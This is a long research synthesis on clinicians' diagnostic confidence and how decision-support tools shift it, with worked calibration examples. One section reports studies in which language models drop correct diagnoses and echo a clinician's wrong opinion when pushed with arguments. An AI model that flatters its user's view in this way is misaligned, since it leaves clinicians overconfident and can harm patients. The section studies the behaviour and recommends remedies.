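Clinicians can say they would seek help without having to do it. *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, by Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, examined what residents do when they can revisit their own diagnoses. Forty-seven residents in Hamilton, Canada, worked quickly through 16 written cases and gave one diagnosis for each. They then went through all the cases again, with instructions to reconsider the evidence and either keep or change each answer. Half could reread the full case, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph of the patient.

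The residents changed 60 of their 745 diagnoses, or 8%. They spent an average of 97 seconds on a case the first time and 17 seconds the second.

The researchers scored each diagnosis 0 for completely wrong, 1 for partly right and 2 for right. Residents revised 18% of the completely wrong diagnoses (28 of 158), 10% of the partly right ones and about 2% of the right ones. They were thus roughly nine times as likely to revise a completely wrong diagnosis as a right one, a much larger difference than in Friedman's data. But they left 82% of their completely wrong diagnoses unchanged.

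Revision also seldom corrected a wrong diagnosis. Sixteen diagnoses went from wrong or partly right to fully right, and three went the other way, so the number of fully right diagnoses rose from 309 to 322. The 18% of incorrect diagnoses described as "revised correctly" in the paper's discussion is the share that residents changed, whether or not the new diagnosis was right. The completely wrong diagnoses that they revised scored an average of only 0.50 out of 2 afterwards. Residents who had the full case in front of them revised more often than the others but were no more accurate.

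Monteiro and colleagues take the low rate of revision as a sign that the residents were generally confident. But they didn't measure confidence, and they also suggest that many residents lacked the knowledge to do better. A resident may strongly suspect that "pneumonia" is wrong and keep it because she can't think of anything else. She would look confident in this experiment, where she couldn't look anything up, but in a clinic she might well open a program that lists alternatives. The 18% is therefore a poor estimate of how often doubt would lead clinicians to consult such a program, and is probably too low. The experiment does make a good case for offering suggestions, since physicians who knew that something was wrong could rarely correct the diagnosis by thinking harder.

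### Evidence that confidence follows accuracy

Aiyer and colleagues found the same weak connection across many kinds of diagnosis. Of the 77 studies in their review, 33 analysed calibration. Another 24 recorded both confidence and accuracy without analysing how well they matched, and 20 had no measure of accuracy. Clinicians were overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others. More experience did not always help, although experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. The reviewers didn't grade the quality of the studies, so the review doesn't show which findings to trust.

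Clinicians' confidence carries some information about whether their diagnoses are right. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) gave eight written cases to each of 117 internal medicine residents at two Dutch hospitals and one American one. They tried to induce errors by first showing the residents similar patients with different diseases, but this didn't work, so they compared right diagnoses with all wrong ones. Mean confidence was about 12 percentage points higher for the right diagnoses (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 15.5), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

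In the same experiment, however, differences in residents' average accuracy accounted for only 3% of the variation in their average confidence. This is compatible with the 12-point difference, because a resident can be more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones even if her general level of confidence has little to do with how good she is. Eight cases are also too few to measure one person's accuracy well, which would weaken the measured relationship between average accuracy and average confidence even if the true one were strong.

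The other result is directly relevant to pull support. Residents wanted additional resources for 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They felt the difference between right and wrong diagnoses, but it hardly affected whether they wanted help, possibly because many of them like to look things up whatever the case. Saying yes also took no effort, so they may have done so out of general diligence as much as doubt about a particular patient.

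In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026), confidence and action were more closely linked among specialists. The study used photographs instead of written cases, but it is one of the few that recorded both confidence and the next step. Almost 70 medical students, residents and board-certified dermatologists looked at 50 images of skin conditions without patient history. For each image, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 33% (a guess) to 100%, and chose whether to do nothing, order tests, consult a colleague or treat.

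Average confidence broadly rose with accuracy across career stages. Dermatologists were 6.3 percentage points overconfident on average and residents 5.5, while the students, who were the least accurate, were 14.8 points overconfident. To see whether participants could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones, Helm and colleagues calculated a correlation called gamma. It compares pairs of answers by the same person, one right and one wrong, that have different confidence ratings. A gamma of 0 means the right answer has the higher rating in half of the pairs, and a gamma of 1 means it always does. The average was 0.35 for dermatologists (about 68% of pairs) and 0.23 for residents (about 62%). The students' average of 0.07 was not distinguishable from chance.

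The researchers used the same statistic to measure how closely confidence was related to the choice to act or do nothing. The figure was 0.53 for dermatologists, 0.24 for residents and 0.09 for students, and the students' figure was again not significant. The dermatologists' decisions thus followed their confidence much more closely than the residents' did, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The measure counts treating the patient as acting, and a doctor may treat because she feels sure, so it isn't a pure test of help-seeking.

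Participants diagnosed the ten melanomas in the set correctly in 62.8% of readings, with an average confidence of 69.2%, so their general level of confidence was not far off. But in 12.1% of readings, about a third of the 37.2% that were wrong, they missed the melanoma and recommended no test, consultation or treatment. Similarly, Friedman's residents would have sought no help with 27% of their errors.

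### Why an informative signal can be a poor trigger

These findings are compatible. Average confidence can differ between two groups of cases even when most of the individual ratings overlap, so a clinician's doubt about a particular case may not be a reliable trigger for seeking help.

Suppose a physician's confidence averages 62% when she is right and 50% when she is wrong, the same 12-point difference that Staal and colleagues found. Suppose also that her ratings form a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. She decides to open a diagnostic program whenever her confidence falls below some cut-off. The cut-off determines how many errors she catches and how many right diagnoses she checks needlessly:

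| She consults when confidence is below | Wrong diagnoses caught | Right diagnoses also checked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 67% | 80% | 60% |
| 76% | 90% | 76% |

The two columns would be equal if her confidence contained no information. They differ at every cut-off, so she does better than chance. But to catch most of her errors, she would also have to consult the program about most of the patients she has diagnosed correctly.

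The trade-off looks worse when errors are rare, as one would hope they are outside an experiment with deliberately hard cases. Imagine that she gets 90 of 100 patients right and uses the 67% cut-off. She consults the program about 8 of her 10 wrong diagnoses and 54 of her 90 right ones. Only about one consultation in eight then concerns a mistake. In the other seven the program can at best confirm what she already thought, and after a few weeks of this she may stop opening it. (In an easier mix of patients her confidence in right diagnoses would probably be higher, which would spare her some of the 54.)

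The physician's general level of confidence also affects how often she asks for help. A colleague might be just as good at telling her own right diagnoses from her wrong ones, but rate everything 20 points higher, averaging 82% when right and 70% when wrong. With the same 67% cut-off, this colleague would catch only 44% of her errors, because she rarely feels unsure enough to ask. A hospital that tells its staff to consult the program "when in doubt" will get very different behaviour from these two physicians. The weak connection between average confidence and average accuracy suggests that the one who consults less won't reliably be the better diagnostician.

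Meyer's hard cases are a more difficult problem because no cut-off handles them well. If a case misleads nearly everyone and feels only slightly harder than usual, a cut-off low enough to exclude the easy cases will also exclude most of the hard ones. These are also the cases where a list of other diagnoses could help most.

Physicians who rightly doubt a diagnosis may still not seek help. Staal and colleagues found a clear difference in confidence but only a faint one in the wish for resources, and physicians in a busy clinic would also have to find time to type in the case. The hypothetical answers in these experiments may therefore overstate how often unsure physicians would consult a program, at least if entering the case takes several minutes. If the program takes a single click and a few seconds, physicians may consult it more readily than they would approach a colleague.

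### What follows for pull and push support

Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that a button for requesting advice would be enough if physicians always knew when they needed help. Since his results indicated that they often don't, he considered it "suboptimal" to rely on that button alone. But he also warned against constantly giving physicians advice, much of which they don't need. His team's 2001 report likewise recommended combining advice that physicians request (pull) with advice that the system offers unprompted (push).

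In 100 of his residents' difficult cases, a pull program would reach 63 diagnoses, 41 of them wrong. A push program would also reach the other 37, where the residents felt no need for help. Fifteen of those were wrong. Whether the extra interruptions are worthwhile depends on how often the suggestions correct wrong diagnoses and how often they lead residents to abandon right ones. If, purely for illustration, a suggestion corrected 30% of wrong diagnoses and turned 5% of right ones into wrong ones, showing it in those 37 cases would correct between four and five errors and create about one, for a net gain of between three and four right diagnoses.

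Under the same assumptions, unrequested suggestions can easily do more harm than good in routine work. The benefit and harm balance when about one in seven confident diagnoses is wrong. In Friedman's hard cases, 41% of residents' confident diagnoses and about a third of faculty's were wrong. If only 3 in 100 are wrong, the suggestions would correct about one of them and spoil about five of the 97 right ones. Confident physicians presumably change their minds less often than unsure ones, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm. Friedman noted that pull support can also do harm, because physicians who are right but ask for help anyway may receive advice that undoes a correct diagnosis. In his data, this group was larger than the overconfident one.

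There is some experimental evidence that support can help clinicians without their having to ask for it. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, automatically showing doctors an early list of suggested diagnoses raised accuracy by 6 percentage points over the control group. The benefit did not differ significantly between easier and harder cases, so it didn't depend on the doctors recognising which cases were harder. Showing the list automatically wasn't enough by itself, because it brought no clear improvement when doctors saw it only after committing to a diagnosis. The experiment had no group that could ask for the list, so it can't show how much worse a list available only on request would have been.

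A program could also look for signs of doubt without asking physicians anything, by timing their diagnoses. Slow diagnoses are more often wrong. In the experiment by Staal and colleagues, residents took an average of 115 seconds over their right diagnoses and 129 over their wrong ones. In the skin study, dermatologists got 80% right when they answered fastest and 50% when they took longest. But a difference of 14 seconds is small, and a phone call in the middle of a case would obscure it. Physicians also tend to feel less sure when they take longer, so timing would partly duplicate their reported confidence and might miss the same quick, confident mistakes.

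Disagreement is a more promising trigger. The program can work out its own diagnosis in the background and show it only if it differs from the physician's. Penda Health's coloured alerts work much like this. A confident physician with a wrong diagnosis then gets a suggestion she would never have asked for, and one with the right diagnosis isn't interrupted as long as the program agrees with her. How often she is interrupted needlessly depends on the program's accuracy rather than on her ability to tell when she needs help. But if the program makes the same mistake as she does, it shows nothing, and she may take that as agreement and become even more confident.

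## What agreement and disagreement do to confidence

After a clinician makes an initial diagnosis, a decision support tool may suggest the same diagnosis or a different one, in which case she either keeps her own or switches. Suppose a physician is 70% sure that a 50-year-old man with chest pain has acute coronary syndrome. She has reason to be more confident in her diagnosis if the tool also suggests acute coronary syndrome, and less confident in it if the tool suggests aortic dissection, whether or not she switches. A study that averages confidence across all three outcomes can find almost no change, because the increases and decreases cancel out.

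### Opposite movements behind a flat average

A survey of twelve German dermatologists shows this cancellation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) asked each dermatologist to classify 100 close-up images of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless mole and to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The dermatologists later saw the same images with their earlier answers, a neural network's diagnosis and the network's confidence in it. They knew that the network had been right about 80% of the time in earlier tests.

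| | Share of cases | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network agreed | 63% | 67.0% | 79.1% |
| Network disagreed | 37% | 61.7% | 44.3% |
| All cases | 100% | 65.0% | 66.8% |

The dermatologists' confidence rose by 12 points when the network agreed with them and fell by 17 when it disagreed. Their average confidence rose slightly only because agreement was more common. It would have fallen if they had reacted the same way to a network that agreed with them in fewer than about 59% of cases.

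The dermatologists almost never changed their answer after agreement, but they switched in 43% of cases after disagreement. Maron and colleagues don't report confidence after disagreement separately for those who kept their answer and those who switched, but the average across both was 44.3%. If the dermatologists had lost no confidence when they kept their answer, their confidence after switching would have to average about 21%. If they had been as sure of the new diagnosis as of the old one, their confidence after keeping their answer would have to average about 31%. More likely, they felt less sure in both situations.

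When the clinicians and the network disagreed, the clinicians' confidence fell by about 15 points, whether their own diagnosis or the network's was right. The network's displayed confidence could have helped them judge which was right, since it averaged 65% when the network was right and only 33% when the clinicians were. They made some use of it in choosing a diagnosis, switching more often when it was high.

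The survey was small, and all twelve dermatologists were also co-authors of the paper. Their ratings can't be probabilities of being correct, because 44% is lower than the 50% expected from guessing. The 44% is better read as 4.4 on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain". A second look at the images may have contributed to the changes, but it can hardly explain why confidence rose after agreement and fell after disagreement.

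### Surer of the same answer

Radiology residents in a Romanian hospital changed their confidence more often than their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten of them read 112 mammography examinations. The residents gave each breast a category from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they reread the images while able to see an AI program's findings and their own earlier answers.

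The residents changed the category in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 16.7% of readings and fell in only 2.6%. In 325 readings, the residents changed their confidence but kept the category. Asked why, they said in 83% of those readings that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. That reason doesn't fit an unchanged category, so they presumably meant that the AI had reassured them. They said in only 6% of those readings that it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked.

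This reassurance came with mixed gains in accuracy. The residents chose the same category as two expert radiologists in 46.6% of readings before they saw the program's findings and 47.6% afterwards. But they recognised 82% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a possible biopsy, up from 72%.

In the same study, residents changed the category 216 times, mostly in the direction the program's findings pointed. Their confidence fell in 57 readings altogether, so they switched without losing confidence in at least 159 of the 216, or about three-quarters.

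The residents may have lost confidence less often than the dermatologists because the program's findings conflicted with theirs less often. The program found nothing in 65% of readings, and the residents had initially put 68% in the two lowest categories, so the program and the residents probably agreed most of the time. The residents also had a reason to discount some conflicts, since they could look at three-dimensional images that the program had not analysed. Some of the added confidence may also have come from rereading, because the study had no control in which residents reread the images without the program.

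In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students judged 21 images of eardrums. They then saw the same images with diagnostic probabilities from a fictitious AI, which one of the researchers had made up. Average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale. For the 18 images where the fictitious AI was right, confidence rose from 4.0 to 4.3. For the three where it was wrong, confidence stayed at 3.2, although accuracy fell from 41% to 25%.

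These results fit the pattern among the dermatologists. The AI was right on 18 images, and participants had initially diagnosed 67% of these correctly, so it agreed with them about two-thirds of the time. It was wrong on the other three images, so there it contradicted at least the 41% of diagnoses that had been right. The unchanged average of 3.2 may therefore combine gains in confidence for some people with losses for others. This is a guess, because the researchers divided the ratings by whether the AI was right, not by whether it agreed with the participant.

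### Why the older studies conflict

Aiyer and colleagues list four older studies of decision support whose results seem to contradict one another. Differences in what the studies compared explain much of the apparent contradiction. In a 1995 study, adopting the computer's diagnosis was not associated with higher confidence, but in a 2020 study, using decision support was. In studies from 1999 and 2005, clinicians were less confident in decisions where they used the advice than in decisions where they didn't.

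In *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995) gave forty primary care physicians ten vignettes with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also received computer-written reports on the ECGs. Compared with the other physicians, they agreed more often with the patient's actual diagnosis, but also with the report when it was wrong. Because they had the report from the start, the trial can't show whether it confirmed or changed their opinion. The reports could have made some physicians surer by confirming their opinion and others less sure by contradicting it, with little effect on average confidence. With only twenty physicians in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest rise in confidence.

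The rise in confidence in the 2020 study comes from a case in which the program was unlikely to contradict anyone. Neugebauer, Ebert and Vogelmann (2020), in *A clinical decision support system improves antibiotic therapy*, asked 166 German doctors and medical students to diagnose and treat one patient on paper, a 64-year-old woman with fever and burning urination from an upper urinary tract infection. Participants were randomly assigned a decision support program, one of three conventional sources such as the internet or a pocket guide, or no aid. With the program, 57% gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 19% with a conventional source and 8% with no aid. The program's users were also significantly more confident.

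Many of the wrong answers in that experiment were incomplete rather than mistaken. Across all groups, 43% of participants wrote "urinary tract infection" without saying whether it was upper or lower. A suggestion of kidney infection would refine that answer, not contradict it. The program also had a search field for a diagnosis the user already suspected. Participants' confidence ratings covered treatment as well, and the program recommended an antibiotic, dose and duration, so it is not surprising that they felt surer.

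The two studies that found lower confidence compared decisions that used the advice with decisions that didn't. Berner and Maisiak published the first in 1999. In the second, Dreiseitl and Binder's *Do physicians value decision support?*, 52 dermatologists rated 25 images of skin lesions, recommended for or against removing each lesion, and could revise their answers after seeing the system's rating. This comparison can't separate the effect of advice from clinicians' reasons for taking it, because clinicians who are already unsure may be more likely to take advice.

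Suppose a physician makes 50 diagnoses with 80% confidence and 50 with 50% confidence. She adopts the tool's suggestion in 10% of the confident cases and 40% of the unsure ones, and doing so never changes her confidence. Her average confidence is 56% in the 25 cases where she used the advice and 68% in the other 75. If each adopted suggestion had made her 5 percentage points more confident, her average in those 25 cases would still be only 61%. So clinicians can be less confident in the decisions where they took advice than in their other decisions, even if taking it made them more confident.

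The mammography study found strong selection of this kind. Residents changed the category in 23% of the readings they had initially rated 1 for confidence and 27% of those they had rated 2, but in under 4% of those they had rated 5. If the rate of change kept falling between confidence levels 3 and 5, the published percentages imply that, before residents saw the program's findings, their confidence averaged roughly 3.0 to 3.5 in readings where they later changed the category and about 4.0 in the rest.

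(The residents' confidence ratings themselves also changed more often when they started low, but that is weaker evidence. A rating of 5 can't go any higher.)

Selection alone could therefore produce the results from 1999 and 2005, but conflict itself also seems to lower confidence. In the survey by Maron and colleagues, the dermatologists were already 5 points less confident in the cases where the network would disagree with them, and their confidence in those cases fell by another 17 points once it did. The 17-point drop compares the same dermatologists on the same images, so a tendency to be unsure of certain cases can't explain it.

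Selection also can't explain why the two randomised studies had different results, because their participants didn't choose whether to have the tool. A better explanation is that the ECG reports sometimes contradicted the physicians, whereas the antibiotic program mostly made a vague diagnosis more precise and added a treatment. This is plausible but untested, since neither study recorded each participant's answer before showing the advice.

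### How much agreement should raise confidence

Clinicians can reasonably feel more confident in a diagnosis when a tool agrees with it. How much more confident they should feel depends on how often the tool would also have agreed with a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose the man with chest pain has either acute coronary syndrome or an aortic dissection, and the physician has a 70% chance of being right. The tool is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers. Of 100 such patients, she will diagnose about 70 correctly, and the tool will agree with her on 80% of those, or 56. She will misdiagnose about 30, and the tool will make the same mistake on 20% of those, or 6. They agree on 62 patients, and she is right on 56 of them, so her confidence should rise from 70% to about 90% when the tool agrees.

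The physician's and the tool's errors often aren't independent. The tool may mistake a dissection for a heart attack for the same reasons she does. If it agrees with 60% of her wrong diagnoses instead of 20%, and still agrees with 80% of her right ones, she is right in 56 of the 74 cases where they agree. Agreement should then raise her confidence from 70% to only about 76%. If the tool always repeats her diagnosis, it agrees with all 70 right diagnoses and all 30 wrong ones, so her confidence should stay at 70%.

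| The tool's errors | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Her chance of being right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of hers | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 90% |
| Often the same as hers | 56 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 76% |
| Always the same as hers | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% |

In this table, only the independent tool is right 80% of the time. The tool that often shares the clinician's errors is right 68% of the time, and the echoing tool is right 70% of the time, as often as she is. A tool that shares 60% of her errors can still be right 80% of the time, but only if it agrees with 68 of her 70 correct diagnoses. In that case, agreement should raise her confidence to 79%.

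The general formula uses *c* for the clinician's chance of being right, *r* for the share of her right diagnoses that the tool agrees with, and *w* for the share of her wrong ones that it agrees with:

Chance of being right, given agreement = *cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *c*)*w*)

The ratio of *r* to *w* determines how strongly agreement supports the physician's diagnosis. It is 4 for the independent tool and 1 for the echo. A tool with high overall accuracy can still have a low ratio in the cases where the physician needs it. If a patient's symptoms would mislead both the tool and almost any physician, the tool's agreement is very weak evidence that the physician's diagnosis is right.

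Agreement can justify more confidence when there are more than two plausible diagnoses, because two independent mistakes are then less likely to match. If the errors in the first example were spread evenly over four wrong diagnoses, the physician and the tool would make the same mistake in only 1.5 of every 100 patients, and agreement would justify 97% confidence. But errors are rarely spread that evenly, because one wrong diagnosis is usually much more tempting than the others.

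Agreement is weaker evidence when the program gives a long list of suggestions. A program that lists ten diseases will often include the physician's own diagnosis, whether it is right or wrong. If the list includes 95% of her right diagnoses and 60% of her wrong ones, finding her diagnosis on it should raise her confidence only from 70% to 79%.

The dermatologists' data allow a rare check on these calculations because there were only two possible answers. Before seeing the network's diagnosis, the dermatologists were right in 65% of cases. The network agreed with about 85% of their right answers and 23% of their wrong ones, so its errors were almost independent of theirs. When it agreed with them, they were right about 87% of the time, close to the 89% that fully independent errors would give. Their confidence in these cases averaged 79%. The rating scale makes it risky to compare this figure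 directly with their accuracy, but nothing suggests that they gave the network's agreement too much weight on average. Agreement also made them more confident in the cases where both they and the network were wrong.

### When the tool has seen the clinician's diagnosis

The dermatologists' network received only the image, so it couldn't copy their answers, but a language model can copy a physician's. If she types "55-minute history of chest pain, probably acute coronary syndrome, anything else?", the model's answer may depend on her opinion as well as on the patient's symptoms. Its agreement is then weaker evidence that she is right than agreement from a model that wasn't given her opinion.

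Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to eight language models, some in several versions with different amounts of reasoning. Each model first listed its own possible diagnoses. It then received the same case with an expert clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis anyway. The models' lists shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list in 65.8% of runs before they saw it and in 93.5% afterwards.

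Some of that convergence may reflect good reasoning, because the expert's list contained the right diagnosis. A list without the right diagnosis is a better test of whether models repeat a clinician's errors. When Lopez and colleagues supplied one, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop varied widely between models, from almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to nothing measurable for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning.

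A simulated clinician also argued with the models. When GPT-4o's initial diagnosis was wrong, an argument for the right one always changed its answer. When its initial diagnosis was right, a good argument for a wrong one changed its answer 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed their answers much less often, in 26% to 28% of cases when the clinician was right and 6% to 7% when the clinician was wrong.

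To illustrate how these rates affect the agreement calculation, suppose again that the physician has a 70% chance of being right, and that a model starts with an independent diagnosis that is right 80% of the time. She then argues for her diagnosis whenever the model disagrees. If the model switches to her diagnosis as often as GPT-4o did, it will end up agreeing with all her right diagnoses and about 98% of her wrong ones, so its final agreement should leave her confidence barely above 70%. If it switches as rarely as the reasoning versions of GPT-5, its final agreement still justifies about 89% confidence. She would have to know which kind of model she was using, because its final agreement would look the same to her in either case.

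A clinician's opinion seems to influence language models less when it comes without reasons. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 multiple-choice questions about patients and told them which answer a clinician had chosen. When a model's own answer differed, it switched to a medical student's choice in 2% to 4% of cases and to a specialist's in 6% to 14%. But when the researchers added a plausible, made-up argument for a wrong answer, the models abandoned about 30% of their initially correct answers.

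The model's stated confidence may not help clinicians recognise when it is echoing their answer. In the experiments where the clinician gave an answer without reasons, Zhu and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence averaged about 90% for wrong decisions and one or two percentage points higher for right ones. When the clinician added a valid argument, the gap between right and wrong decisions grew to about ten points.

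Neither team measured how physicians react when a language model repeats their own opinion. But the dermatologists and radiology residents mostly became more confident when a program supported their answer, and a physician who doesn't realise the model is repeating her has no reason to react differently. If her confidence was well calibrated at 70% and the repetition raises it to 90%, she becomes 20 points overconfident without changing her diagnosis.

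A clinician can make the model's agreement more informative by asking for its diagnosis before revealing hers, as Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that tend to conform. In their experiments, telling the model that the clinician wasn't confident in her reasoning restored the accuracy that three models had lost to misleading lists of diagnoses, without removing the benefit of good ones. Withholding a diagnosis is harder with tools that read the patient's record. Penda Health's AI Consult, for example, checks the diagnosis after the clinician has entered it.

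Even when the physician asks the model first, its answer isn't fully independent of her judgment, because she chooses which facts to type in. If she already suspects acute coronary syndrome, she may describe the chest pain in detail and leave out the difference in blood pressure between the man's arms. The model could then agree with her diagnosis without having seen it, only because she left out the evidence against it.

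## Confidence after wrong suggestions

A common worry about diagnostic decision support is that clinicians who accept a wrong suggestion become more confident than they were before seeing it. Many researchers have planted wrong suggestions in experiments, but few also asked clinicians how confident they were both before and after seeing them.

### Confirmed in a mistake, or drawn away from the right answer

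Suppose the man with chest pain has an aortic dissection and the tool suggests acute coronary syndrome. A physician who had already made that diagnosis will probably feel surer of it, as clinicians usually do when a tool agrees with them. Her diagnosis is no worse than before, but she may have lost the doubt that would have led her to order a scan.

A second physician correctly diagnoses dissection with 60% confidence, then switches to acute coronary syndrome because of the tool's wrong suggestion. The change in her confidence is harder to predict, because the suggestion contradicted her original diagnosis. She becomes more confident only if she is more than 60% sure of her new diagnosis.

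A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the tool may have reached it independently or been misled by the tool, and researchers who record only final diagnoses can't tell which happened. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, gives an idea of how common independent errors may be. Physicians could see a wrong suggestion in 51 consultations, and they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). In another 47 consultations, the tool produced a wrong suggestion that physicians couldn't see, and they still gave that diagnosis in 19 (40%). The difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, it means that about seven in ten of the physicians who seemed to follow a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake without it.

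### Fifty GPs and a fictitious AI

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021) recorded GPs' diagnoses and confidence before and after advice that was sometimes wrong. Fifty GPs, most with less than five years' experience, judged ten pictures of skin lesions with short written details about each patient. For each lesion, they chose one of seven diagnoses and a management plan, and rated their confidence in their decisions on a five-point scale, which the paper reports as a percentage. They then saw a fictitious AI's advice and could change any of their answers.

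| Cases | Lesions | AI's diagnosis | Right diagnoses, before and after | Mean confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 2 benign, 3 malignant | Right | 73.6%, 86.8% | 66.8%, 79.5% |
| Uncertain (picture hard to interpret or marked for biopsy) | 2 benign, 1 malignant | Right | 28%, 50% | 61.8%, 63.3% |
| Wrong advice | 1 benign, 1 malignant | Wrong | 46%, 22% | 60.0%, 65.7% |

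(For the uncertain cases the paper gives 37.5% and 54%, but those figures give the one malignant lesion as much weight as the two benign ones together. The table counts every answer equally.)

Wrong advice cut the share of correct diagnoses from 46% to 22% and the share of correct management plans from 54% to 25%. After the AI called the malignant lesion benign, the share of GPs who chose the correct plan for it fell from 76% to 46%. Mean confidence rose by 5.7 points under wrong advice, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that wrong advice did not affect confidence.

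Most of that rise came from a single picture. GPs' confidence rose from 58.5% to 67% for the benign lesion that the AI labelled malignant, but only from 62.5% to 64% for the malignant one that it labelled benign. Perhaps GPs felt safer with the first mistake, since referring a harmless lesion to a specialist rarely hurts anyone. With only one lesion for each type of mistake, though, the difference may come from the particular pictures.

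The paper doesn't say directly how many GPs the AI drew away from a right diagnosis, but its test statistic gives the answer. McNemar's test compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed the other way. Fifty GPs and two lesions make 100 answers, and right answers fell by 24. If 24 answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, the statistic is (24 − 1)²/24 = 22.04, which is exactly the published value. The 100 answers therefore divide like this:

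- 22 were right and stayed right.
- 24 were right and became wrong.
- 54 were wrong and stayed wrong.

The GPs abandoned just over half of their correct diagnoses (24 of 46). Even so, most of their wrong final diagnoses (54 of 78) had been wrong before they saw the AI's suggestion. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were much less easily swayed, keeping their own judgement against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

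Micocci and colleagues report only the average confidence for all 100 answers, so we can't tell how confidence changed in the 24 that went from right to wrong. If confidence rose by 15 points in the 54 answers that were wrong throughout and fell by 5 points in the other 46, the average would rise by 5.8 points, almost exactly the published figure. The data are therefore compatible with GPs becoming less confident when the AI led them away from a right answer.

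### Why steady confidence can still be a calibration failure

Calibration can get worse without any rise in confidence. Under wrong advice, the gap between the GPs' confidence and their accuracy grew from 14 points (60% − 46%) to about 44 (65.7% − 22%). If their confidence had stayed at 60%, the gap would still have grown to 38 points, so about four-fifths of the increase came from lower accuracy. The disputed 5.7-point rise in confidence accounts for the rest. To keep the gap at 14 points, their confidence would have had to fall to 36%.

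The exact gaps are somewhat uncertain because percentages from a five-point scale may not be probabilities of being right. But the direction doesn't depend on the scale, since the same GPs looked at the same lesions, were right half as often as before and felt no less sure.

Micocci and colleagues interpret the steady confidence more favorably, as a sign that the AI did not completely reassure GPs who had doubts. That may describe how they felt, but a GP who has just switched from the right diagnosis to a wrong one and feels just as sure has no more reason than before to ask for a second opinion. Confidence also held steady under wrong advice in the middle-ear experiment, while accuracy fell. The two studies together included only five images with wrong advice, three of them in the middle-ear experiment.

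Some overconfidence is unavoidable in cases that researchers have picked because the tool gets them wrong. A clinician who follows a tool that is usually right should be fairly confident, and since she can't know which suggestions are wrong, she will be too confident in those. Over all ten lesions, the GPs' mean confidence rose from about 64% to 72% and their accuracy from about 54% to 63%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed between 9 and 10 points.

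The GPs felt less confident when the advice was wrong (65.7%) than in the everyday cases, where it was right (79.5%). But they felt slightly more confident with wrong advice than in the uncertain cases (63.3%), even though they diagnosed the uncertain cases correctly more than twice as often.

### Clinicians who find the evidence themselves

Clinicians can also become attached to a wrong answer through their own searching. In *The Impact of an Online Evidence System on Confidence in Decision Making*, Westbrook, Gosling and Coiera (2005) asked 44 doctors and 31 clinical nurse consultants to answer eight clinical scenarios before and after using online evidence resources. The researchers didn't plant any wrong suggestions, so the study is only indirect evidence about decision support.

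Before searching, doctors answered 37% of the scenarios correctly and nurses 18%. Of the clinicians with right answers, 56% were confident or very confident in them, compared with 34% of those with wrong answers. After searching, both groups were right half the time.

More than half of the clinicians who kept a wrong answer after the search said they were confident or very confident in the evidence they had found. They resemble physicians whose mistakes are confirmed by a tool, except that they had some control over what they found. For example, a doctor who suspects acute coronary syndrome can search only for that and read nothing about problems with the aorta.

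The earlier 34% were confident in their answers, whereas this "more than half" refers to confidence in the evidence, so comparing the two figures can't show whether searching made clinicians with wrong answers more confident. The clinicians who kept a wrong answer may also have been the most confident in it from the beginning.

Clinicians who had no answer before they searched were equally confident in the evidence whether it led them to a right answer or a wrong one, so their confidence could not be used to tell which searches had misled them. They had no earlier opinion for the evidence to confirm or contradict, so they judged it on its own merits.

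### Advice shown from the start

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) studied physicians who received advice before forming an opinion. 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-ray cases. Every case came with a diagnosis, supposedly from an AI or an experienced radiologist, and two of the diagnoses were wrong. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and another 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both.

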